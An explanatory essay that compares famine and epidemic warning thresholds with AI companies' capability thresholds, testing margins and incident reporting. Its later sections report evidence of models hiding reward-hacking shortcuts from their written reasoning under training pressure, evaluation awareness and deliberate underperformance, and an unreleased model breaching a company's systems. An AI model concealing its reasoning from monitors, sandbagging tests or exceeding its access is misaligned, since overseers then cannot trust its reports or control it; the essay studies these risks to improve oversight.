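On 23 September 2026, analysts warned of a risk of famine in Baidoa, a city in southwest Somalia where hundreds of thousands of people have taken refuge from conflict and hunger. According to *A new risk of famine arises* (2026), from the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit for Somalia (FSNAU), in the most likely scenario the displaced people in Baidoa would remain in Emergency from October to December, with about 26,000 of them in Catastrophe. They would face a risk of famine if El Niño brought worse flooding and displaced more people than expected, especially if aid remained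 insufficient.

The warning was well justified, even though the 26,000 people were only about 5 percent of Baidoa's displaced population, a quarter of the share needed to meet the food criterion for famine. Forecasters gave a 75 percent chance that this El Niño would be stronger than any since 1950. Reuters' *Thousands of displaced in southwest Somalia could be in famine by year-end* (2026) also reported that food aid would reach only 70,400 Somalis a month, or 1.3 percent of those in need.

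The severe floods did not come. IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026), an update published in late November, withdrew the famine warning based on new data on food, malnutrition, deaths and displacement. It still classified the displaced people of Baidoa as in Emergency, but lowered the national estimate of people in Crisis or worse from 5.4 million to 5.3 million. FAO reported that no Somali population was still projected to be in Catastrophe. The main forecast for Baidoa had therefore also been too pessimistic, though by much less than a forecast of famine would have been.

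The warning was that famine could occur if the flooding was severe. The flooding wasn't severe, so the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right or a false alarm.

Another Somali warning from the same year ended differently. In April, FEWS NET (2026) reported that malnutrition in Burhakaba, a district near Baidoa, had passed the 30 percent famine line, and it described a "credible risk" of famine in the surrounding farming areas. Malnutrition in the district then fell from 37.1 percent in April to 22.6 percent in August. FSNAU attributes most of the improvement to expanded health and nutrition aid and better access to food. FEWS NET later wrote that the feared crop failure from poor rains had not happened, though the harvest was well below average. Aid and luck with the rains both helped, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

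Conditional warnings would be easier to judge if they came with probabilities. If analysts gave a one-in-five chance of famine in each of 50 warnings, about 10 famines should follow. If none did, either the analysts had overestimated the danger or their warnings had brought enough aid to prevent famine. A phrase such as "realistic chance" is too vague to check like this. However, officials might treat a one-in-five chance as permission to do nothing.

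### One case or a weekly rate

Epidemic thresholds differ by disease because a single case can be an emergency for some diseases and routine for others. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza. They must also report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

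National health services use single-case thresholds for outbreaks too. One laboratory-confirmed case of Ebola counts as an outbreak, and so does one confirmed, locally acquired case of cholera in an area that had none. These diseases are normally absent, so a confirmed case is very unlikely to be normal variation. They can also spread quickly: if each patient infects two others, one case leads to 32 new cases in the fifth round of infection, and health workers have far more contacts to trace.

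A single-case rule would be useless for meningitis in the African meningitis belt, which runs from Senegal to Ethiopia. Some people there get meningitis every dry season, so the alarm would sound every year. Health officials instead watch for an unusual number of suspected cases in a week. WHO's thresholds, which date from a revision in 2014, depend on the size of the district:

| Population | Alert threshold | Epidemic threshold |
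|---|---|---|
| 30,000 to 100,000 | 3 suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week, and at least 2 cases | 10 suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week |
| Under 30,000 | 2 suspected cases in a week, or more cases than in past non-epidemic years | 5 suspected cases in a week, or cases doubling each week over three weeks |

In a district of 60,000, two suspected cases in a week reach the alert threshold and six reach the epidemic threshold. Small populations need a separate rule because one or two cases can change their rates sharply. In a town of 10,000, a single case is a rate of 10 per 100,000.

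At the alert threshold, health workers investigate, collect spinal fluid samples to identify the germ, and prepare for an epidemic. At the epidemic threshold, they start mass vaccination if there is a vaccine against that germ. More false alarms are acceptable at the alert threshold because a few laboratory tests cost much less than vaccinating a district.

In 2014 WHO also lowered its meningitis thresholds, which had been 5 cases per 100,000 people for an alert and usually 15 for an epidemic. It did so because a new vaccine had sharply reduced the type of meningitis behind the largest epidemics, and the smaller epidemics that remained could end before a district reached the old thresholds. Malaria services in many countries adjust their thresholds to the local pattern by comparing each week's cases with the same week in earlier years.

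The difference between Ebola and meningitis also raises the question, though only by analogy, of whether AI developers should treat a single event or a change in rate as a warning. If no earlier model could complete a particular dangerous task, one verified success is important, much like a first case of Ebola. Fraudulent emails written with AI are already common, so an analyst would learn almost nothing from one more, and only a change in the rate would be informative.

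### How many alarms are real

A warning rule with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity can still raise more false alarms than real ones. If 5 percent of a service's 1,000 districts are heading for a crisis, the rule catches 45 of the 50 real crises and raises false alarms in 95 of the other 950 districts. Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32 percent) are real, although the rule is right about 90 percent of districts. If only 2 percent of districts are heading for a crisis, about one alarm in six is real.

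The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When a harm is rare, improving specificity increases the share of alarms that are real more than improving sensitivity does. If the service raises sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent, that share rises only from 32 to 33 percent. If it raises specificity to 95 percent instead, the share rises to 49 percent, because districts without a crisis outnumber those with one by 19 to 1.

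Combining indicators is another way to change the balance. Suppose the service has three indicators, each with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, and that their errors are independent of one another:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real crises caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three is over its line | 50 | 257 | 16% |
| One chosen indicator is over its line | 45 | 95 | 32% |
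| Two chosen indicators are both over | 41 | 10 | 81% |
| All three are over | 36 | 1 | 97% |

The famine criteria work like the rule in the last row, which requires all three indicators to agree. Analysts can then be nearly certain, which matters when declaring a famine, but the rule misses 14 of the 50 crises. A loose rule suits a cheap response, such as sending a survey team. Whether an alarm that is right one time in three justifies shipping food depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

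Real indicators are less neat than this. Malnutrition and deaths share causes, so the two indicators are often wrong at the same time. They also cross their thresholds at different times. In Somalia in 2011, an area whose death rate was below the famine threshold in July could have crossed it in August. A strict rule would therefore catch some of the crises it first misses, but only after more people had died.

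## Setting thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

Famine thresholds are levels of suffering that surveyors can measure. Before a company releases an AI model, there is usually little or no harm to measure, so the company has to base its threshold on how much harm it expects the model to cause or on what the model can do.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For a member of the public, Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below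 1 in a million. An AI company might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

A capability threshold is a defined model ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, that a developer says requires stronger safeguards. Testers can check for that ability without estimating how many people would misuse it.

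Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because capability is only a proxy for harm. Publishing a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its finished model carries is acceptable. But they think risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to base decisions on, and a company that has to stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on these when deciding whether to release a model.

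Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 percent chance per year of a certain catastrophic attack. Analysts believe 200 groups attempt it each year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, which makes the yearly chance 0.2 percent. A model that made every group five times as likely to succeed would raise it to 1 percent, so the capability threshold is a fivefold improvement. If there are really 600 groups, the same model raises the chance to 3 percent. A capability threshold still depends on guesses about attackers, but analysts can make those guesses in advance, when they have no launch date to meet.

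AI companies have mostly neglected the first step, which is defining how much risk they will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on this step, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may be more careful in practice. But outsiders can't check whether a capability threshold is in the right place if they don't know what level of risk it is supposed to prevent.

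The EU's AI Act instead bases its threshold on training compute, classifying general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to select models for closer examination.

### Three companies' levels for cyberattack

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic define their levels for cyberattack very differently:

| Developer | Level | What a model at this level can do |
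|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Help with complex break-ins, or with developing attacks on software flaws that defenders don't yet know about |
| OpenAI | Critical | Given suitable tools and access, discover unknown flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems, with no human directing it step by step |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
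| Anthropic | None | No threshold for cyberattack |

The summary of High is based on Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, and the summary of Critical is based on OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for High, and also during development for Critical. OpenAI may soon change these levels, since it said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

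Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one for automated research.

Donors can compare IPC phases across countries because Phase 4 has the same malnutrition cut-off in Sudan as in Somalia. The AI companies' levels can't be compared this way. OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do to a computer system, whereas Google DeepMind's level describes the extra harm that would follow, compared with a world without generative AI. A model that can't find new flaws by itself, but makes thousands of mediocre criminals more effective, could reach Google DeepMind's level and still be below Critical. Anthropic has no cyber level to assign to such a model.

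The levels for chemical and biological weapons also measure different things, although they look more alike. Google DeepMind has a lower "tracked" level for models that could help attackers with low to medium resources do significant harm, and a critical level for severe harm. Anthropic's two thresholds differ in the kind of help the model gives. The first covers significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The second covers models that would let a well-funded team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model that helped a chemistry graduate carry out an attack too small to be catastrophic might reach Google DeepMind's tracked level without reaching either of Anthropic's.

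### Alert thresholds and the safety margin

A company that discovers a dangerous ability only when a model reaches the capability threshold may have no safeguards ready. Google DeepMind therefore runs "early warning evaluations", which it has planned since the first version of its framework. The aim was to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024).

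Staff start with a specific way a model could cause severe harm and test for the abilities involved. In these tests, they try to give the model the tools and computing time people are likely to use with it. They normally do a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, then check later versions for gains large enough to require another full assessment.

The alert threshold marks the point at which a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It can be based on test results, expert opinion and other evidence. As with the alert threshold for meningitis, crossing it leads first to an investigation. Experts judge how close the model is to the critical level, and the company then plans its response. If they find that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. The company may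 also test more often if progress speeds up and its "safety buffer" becomes too small.

The framework doesn't give a number for the buffer. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement. That reliance is a particular problem when the company moves an alert threshold, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenient alarm.

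A simple formula, which is not any company's published rule, shows how large the buffer needs to be:

alert level = danger level − growth per month × (months between tests + months needed to install safeguards)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on a 100-point test. Scores rise by 5 points a month, the company tests every three months, and it needs one month to install safeguards. The alert level is 80 − 5 × (3 + 1), or 60.

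The worst case is a model that just misses the alert level. It scores 59 in January, so nobody acts. In April it scores 74 and sets off the alert, and by May, when the safeguards are ready, it has reached 79. If the alert level were 65, a model that scored 64 in January would reach 79 in April and pass 80 within days, several weeks before the safeguards were ready.

A company that tests less often needs a lower alert level. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In the example, that change would lower the alert level from 60 to 45. The company would have more false alarms, but each would require only an investigation.

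### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes steady growth, but scores can jump. GPT-5 scored 27 percent on capture-the-flag hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). That is a gain of about 16 points a month, compared with 5 in the example. The August score would not have triggered an alert set at 60. By November, at the same rate of growth, scores would have been about a week from the danger level, and the company would still have needed a month to install safeguards.

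Growth that fast would require an alert level of about 15, which GPT-5 had already passed. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach High. That is a sensible precaution when abilities are growing this quickly, but an alarm that is always on can't show which models need the most urgent attention.

The formula also assumes that the test reveals everything the model can do. If weak testing methods make scores 10 points too low, a model becomes dangerous at a measured score of 70 instead of 80, and the alert level must fall from 60 to 50. In a 2024 review of its own testing, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or giving it several attempts and keeping the best.

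Anthropic's policy at the time also included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to leave room for models to grow before they became dangerous. The review found that the tests in one area weren't explicitly designed to establish that buffer, and that existing techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

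### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how far test results can lag behind a model's real abilities. They make these assumptions:

- Testers can rank all dangers on a single scale of severity.
- The tests have a detection rate at each level of the scale, which can be higher at some levels than at others.
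- The testers' estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test detects it.
- Tests never detect an ability that the model lacks.

Under these assumptions, the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the detection rate is the same at every level, the chance that testers have missed a crossing is:

chance of a miss = e^(−detection rate × levels past the threshold)

With a detection rate of 0.5, testers would miss 61 percent of models that are one level past the threshold and 37 percent of those two levels past it. With a rate of 2, they would miss 14 percent and 2 percent, respectively. The average estimate settles below the true level by about 1 ÷ the detection rate, which is two levels for the weaker tests and half a level for the stronger ones.

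In one example, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and assume that AI advances one level per time step. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the expected delay in noticing the crossing from 1.5 steps to 0.5. Even the weaker tests eventually detect the crossing more than 90 percent of the time, because they cover every level equally well.

The results are much worse if testers run out of hard tests. In a second example, the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to design tests for more dangerous models. The weaker tests then miss the crossing 40 percent of the time, and the stronger ones about 10 percent. The expected delay for the weaker tests falls to 1.27 steps, but only because the average leaves out crossings that testers never notice. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, both sets of tests can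 miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

Testers who test only for the most severe dangers can't see a model approaching the threshold and may have no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of AI and harder tests for future models.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any company's actual delay. Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and it is hard to infer detection rates from published test results. Real tests can also raise false alarms, which their model rules out. But the basic result matters for the margin formula. A developer should allow for how much its tests are likely to miss as well as for growth, and should build hard tests before models can pass them.

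### Thresholds that depend on observed effects

An area can meet the famine scale's death-rate criterion only after people have died, so the warning comes late. Capability thresholds mostly avoid this problem. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra, a warning much like "risk of famine". After further tests, it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, before release. But testing before release doesn't guarantee a warning before any harm occurs. Axios reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

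Thresholds for automated AI research are closer to the death-rate criterion. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first level only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past, so the company can't confirm this until the acceleration has happened. Faster research leaves less time to prepare for what the next models can do, though it isn't a harm in itself.

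Anthropic considers its research threshold met if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. At double the pace, two years' normal progress happens in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

A company that waited to observe a doubling would detect it late because, like a famine mortality survey, it would be averaging in months from before the change. If the pace doubled three months ago, the average over the past year is (9 × 1 + 3 × 2) ÷ 12, or only 1.25 times the old pace. Anthropic's policy avoids some of this delay because an expected doubling also counts, much as the IPC can project a famine before it begins.

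In November 2026, Anthropic used that provision. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a filing in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

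### Would a shared scale settle disagreements?

Experience with famines suggests that people can resolve disagreements more easily when they use the same scale. A dispute between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides a partial test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data.

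METR judged Anthropic's models against Anthropic's own threshold and had access to private data, but the two still disagreed. Because they used the same definition, readers can see what the disagreement is about. IPC committees have a similar problem, since their manual allows different classifications of the same evidence. A shared scale can narrow a disagreement, but people also need to agree on how to measure what it describes.

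Without a shared scale, it may be unclear whether two assessments disagree. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind assigned the same model to different cyber levels, both could be right by their own definitions. A shared scale also makes mistakes easier to find. Researchers could detect the IPC's apparent undercount of hungry people because committees in 33 countries had used the same phases. They could not do a similar check across three sets of AI levels that measure different things.

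One argument against a common scale is that AI testing is changing too quickly. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its earlier policies tied capability levels to numbered sets of safeguards, called "AI Safety Levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the numbered levels in its industry-wide recommendations with a requirement that developers make a strong argument for safety. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment under this requirement.

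Recent history supports this caution. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July, changing its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in the process. A common limit of 50 percent on OpenAI's hacking exercises would have seemed distant in August 2025, but a model had passed it by November. Companies might also keep using an outdated number because it was official, even after better tests showed that a model was dangerous.

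This argument is strong against fixing common test scores now, but weaker against agreeing on common capability levels. Companies could define a level with a description, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help", and let an independent body update the tests each year. Humanitarian agencies also revise their numbers. WHO lowered its meningitis thresholds, for example, but an alert still meant that health workers should investigate. Anthropic itself wants outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments and countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

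Separate scales also cause problems when companies revise them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Without a record of each change and the reason for it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has improved its methods or relaxed its standards. If an independent body maintained the common levels and published its reasons for each revision, a company that wanted a looser threshold would have to argue for it in public.

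## Warning when data are missing or unreliable

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a place or a model has crossed it. Surveyors may be unable to reach starving people, and a government may hide an outbreak to protect its trade. In AI, training can also change the behaviour that testers rely on as an indicator.

### Where surveyors cannot go

The worst famines tend to occur where surveyors can't work, because fighting blocks both food and surveyors. The gaps also bias the national figures. Suppose a country has ten districts of 100,000 people each. Surveyors reach eight of them and find that 10 percent of people are severely hungry, or 80,000 people. In the two districts closed by fighting, the rate is 40 percent, or another 80,000 people. The surveys miss half of the country's severely hungry people, even though each survey is accurate for its own district.

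Lack of money, like lack of access, can leave data missing. IFPRI's *When crises disappear from view* (2026) reports that funding cuts and shrinking surveys have left major gaps in food security data, including in Somalia and Nigeria. Modelling and satellites can fill some of these gaps, but IFPRI argues that they can't replace data collected on the ground.

On IPC maps, areas with too little evidence are grey, so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for a lack of hunger. But a grey area doesn't tell a donor to send food. In 2019 the IPC therefore added a class called "Famine Likely" to its manual, for places where the available evidence indicates famine but is too thin to confirm it. In 2022 it renamed the class "Famine with reasonable evidence". The IPC's manual and later fact sheet set these minimum requirements:

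| | Famine with solid evidence | Famine with reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Food, malnutrition and deaths | Reliable evidence on all three, normally from direct measurement | Clear evidence that two of the three have reached the famine threshold, and a reasoned judgement that the third probably has |
| Supporting evidence | At least four other pieces, two of them from the current season | The same |
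| Outside review | Required | Required |
| Response called for | Immediate large-scale action | The same, plus urgent collection of more data |

The two classes describe equally severe hunger and differ only in how sure analysts are, so a donor who sends less food because the evidence is only "reasonable" is misreading the label. Because its uncertainty is about the evidence, the second class also differs from "risk of famine", which concerns an uncertain future.

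### Making do with rough evidence

The partial-evidence rules let analysts use quicker measurements. A health worker can wrap a tape around a child's upper arm in seconds, without scales or a height board. The tape and the usual weight-for-height measure identify different children as malnourished, so the famine cut-off for the tape is 15 percent of children instead of 30. Analysts can also take death rates from hospital records or community reporting, as well as from household surveys.

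Analysts can also infer how many households are starving, using at least four pieces of evidence and two lines of reasoning. For example, they might extrapolate from a similar camp nearby and trace how a siege has affected food supplies.

Where access is very limited, the manual lets analysts use evidence from visits lasting a few hours, including grave counts and interviews with local people. Analysts can also measure people who have just fled, if they account for the length of the journey. A family that has walked for ten days may be much thinner than the neighbours who stayed behind, but the weakest may never have left. Analysts therefore have to record how they chose the people they measured, and they can't publish the usual table of how many people are in each phase.

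Reviewers have rejected evidence that was too thin. In Yemen, analysts had applied data from one district, Abs, to two others, Midi and Haradh. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2022) found this implausible and concluded that the evidence did not support a famine classification in either place. That finding did not establish how hungry people there were. In Pibor county, South Sudan, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2020) likewise advised against treating the east like the west, because the two areas differed in livelihoods and exposure to floods and conflict.

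IPC's 2024 fact sheet lists four confirmed famines since 2011, and two of them relied on the partial-evidence class. One was in Pibor in 2020, and the other was in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's North Darfur, where violence had severely restricted access by July 2024. The World Peace Foundation (2024) lists the Zamzam finding as famine with reasonable evidence. If the IPC had required full evidence, it would probably have confirmed no famine between 2017 and late 2024.

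Relying on fewer indicators raises the risk of error. In the earlier example of 1,000 districts, requiring two indicators instead of three caught 41 of the 50 real crises rather than 36, but increased false alarms from 1 to about 10. Accepting those extra false alarms is reasonable when the third measurement can't be taken until a war ends.

Analysts still have to ask what each substitute measures. IPC's *SUDAN* (2026) reports a sharp rise in admissions for severe malnutrition in North and South Darfur. Admissions data are available sooner than survey results, but they count only children whose families can reach an open clinic. If fighting closes the clinic, admissions fall to zero while hunger gets worse.

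### A government with reasons to stay silent

In November 2002, people in Guangdong, in southern China, began falling ill with an unknown pneumonia, later named SARS. Local officials knew about the outbreak by January, but China gave WHO no case figures until 11 February 2003, when it reported 305 cases and five deaths. By then, rumours of a deadly illness were circulating by email and text message. On 21 February, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

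The undercounting continued into April, when a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted. On 20 April, officials raised the city's count from 37 to 339. WHO eventually recorded 8,096 probable cases worldwide and 774 deaths.

China's silence didn't break the treaty then in force, which required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO depended on what governments chose to tell it. The treaty's 2005 version covers any event that could become an international emergency, and Article 9 lets WHO use reports from other sources, such as journalists, doctors and laboratories.

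WHO must first ask the government concerned to verify such a report, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If it refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. The government can still delay disclosure, but it can no longer prevent it by staying silent.

The first weeks of Covid-19 tested this arrangement. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and the disease-reporting service ProMED carried a similar report. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received some on 3 January. Compared with SARS, unofficial sources had cut the delay from months to days, but they could not make the government share everything it knew.

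### How rumours complement case counts

Event-based surveillance is health officials' term for scanning news, social media and rumours. Regular case counts better show how large an outbreak is and whether it is growing. However, clinics can count only the diseases they recognise, and in 2002 no reporting form listed SARS. A news story about nurses falling ill can reveal a disease before it has a name.

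Most rumours are false or trivial, so officials need ways to check them. Suppose only one in 200 news reports of a mystery illness reflects a real outbreak, and a jump in sales of fever medicine is ten times as likely during an outbreak as at other times. If officials see such a jump, the chance of a real outbreak rises from 0.5 percent to about 5 percent. A second sign of the same strength, such as a surge in school absences, raises it to about 33 percent, which is easily enough to justify sending someone to take samples.

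The calculation works only if the signs are independent. Ten newspapers repeating the same rumour are hardly stronger evidence than one. Scanning also fails if nobody follows up. In late November 2002, a Canadian system called GPHIN picked up a Chinese-language report of an unusual respiratory outbreak in Guangdong, but WHO did not issue a global alert until 12 March 2003.

### The price of reporting early

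South Africa's scientists identified a heavily mutated form of the Covid-19 virus in November 2021, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November, as the treaty asks. WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States soon barred most travellers from eight countries in the region. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants.

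The bans also targeted the country that had found the variant, although Omicron had already reached other countries. Dutch scientists later detected it in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it.

Travel bans can delay a local epidemic. If cases double every three days and a ban stops 90 percent of infected travellers, the epidemic starts about ten days later than it would have. Ten days is useful for preparing hospitals or giving booster doses. But much of the harm from a ban falls on the country that reported the variant, which gives the next country to find one a reason not to report it.

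Suppose a government expects to lose $1 billion in trade if it reports an outbreak and $3 billion if others discover that it hid one. If we count only trade losses, and not the lives that early action would save, hiding the outbreak is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. If travel bans double the cost of reporting, hiding it is cheaper up to a chance of two in three. Scanning for rumours makes discovery more likely, and imposing fewer travel bans makes reporting cheaper, but neither stops a government from pressuring its own analysts.

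An AI company faces a similar choice when a test goes badly. Announcing the result frankly could delay a product or bring in regulators, while a competitor that discloses less carries on. This is a reason to protect companies that report early and to have sources of information other than the company.

### When the indicator responds to training

People, unlike rainfall, can react to being measured. A family that hopes for aid may exaggerate its hunger in a survey, but surveyors can check the answers against a child's weight.

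AI models differ from both because developers adjust them in response to measurements of their behaviour. If a developer trains a model to stop showing a sign of trouble, the sign may disappear while the trouble remains. A model may also behave differently when tested, so a good test result doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use.

OpenAI has found models reasoning about feedback and oversight that were not part of their assigned task. It notes that this reasoning is harmless in itself, but that models need it to get around some safeguards and that it may not stay visible in their written reasoning. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of chemical and biological risks includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

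Google's report also contains direct evidence that training can hide a sign of trouble. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to take a shortcut (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). To estimate what happens when training directly targets the written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing training run that had done this. The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 percent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

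Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. If those signs track the real number, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the written reasoning left out rose from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on that reasoning would have seen stated shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the model was improving slightly. If they had only counted suspicious words, they would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

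In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the lack of mentions in the other run. The run was small and not part of training any model Google released, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Testers may not know how far they can trust an indicator. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not exist yet.

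### Which remedies carry over to AI

A partial-evidence class would suit AI well because outside evaluators often lack the time or access to run every test, and a developer may not have run a slow trial with people before launch. A rule modelled on the IPC's could draw on difficult tests, trials with people, and records of what a model had done in real use. It might class the model as above a capability threshold if two of these three kinds of evidence showed that it was, and experts judged that the third probably would too.

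A model that has probably crossed a threshold would have to get the same safeguards as one confirmed to have crossed it. Otherwise a company could keep a model in the milder class by not running a test. An independent committee would need to review each judgement, as happens for famine, because companies and their critics will disagree about what "probably" means. False alarms would do more harm than they do for famine if they delayed useful models, though a company could lift the safeguards once it had better evidence.

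Using several independent sources also works for AI, at least when a company keeps quiet. Outside testers, security researchers, employees and customers can all notice something that a company has not announced. As with disease rumours, someone must be responsible for checking these reports and have the standing to ask the company for an answer.

Neither a partial-evidence class nor more testers is enough when the indicator no longer tracks the danger. A partial-evidence class helps when data are missing, but a model that behaves well only under test produces a complete set of reassuring data. Three testers who each miss a problem 30 percent of the time will all miss it less than 3 percent of the time if their errors are independent. But if they all rely on the model's written reasoning, and the problem no longer appears there, all three can miss it.

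Google found the mismatch by comparing the reasoning with the solutions, much as famine analysts compare survey answers with children's weight. The comparison worked because training had changed the two indicators in different ways. For AI, a second source therefore has to be independent of the training as well as the company. Developers can help by keeping some indicators out of training and by checking test results against what models do in ordinary use. Even then, agreement between indicators is weaker evidence for AI safety than for rainfall, because a model could have learned to behave well on both.

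## Reporting and counting AI incidents

To compare test results with what models do in use, people need a record of what has gone wrong. AI companies hold most of that record, and laws require them to share only parts of it. Health officials have decades of experience with such reporting rules.

### The outbreak rules

Governments use a decision chart in Annex 2 to the International Health Regulations to decide whether to notify WHO of an event. They must always report a few diseases. Any other event qualifies if officials answer yes to two of four questions: is it serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? Officials must always apply these questions to certain diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, and they can also apply them to an unidentified illness. Because most of the questions are about what could happen, six unexplained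 cases of pneumonia in a port city could qualify before anyone has died.

The treaty's 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO doesn't cover the time it takes to notice an outbreak. In 2021 the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives proposed the 7-1-7 target, which does. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the public health authorities within one day of detecting it, and have the first response measures in place within seven days of notifying them. An early review of 41 outbreaks in five countries found that only 11 met all three deadlines.

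Timing each step separately shows where the delay is. If a country takes 40 days to notice an outbreak and an hour to report it, a stricter reporting deadline won't help. The country needs better clinics and laboratories.

### What AI companies must report

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

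- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
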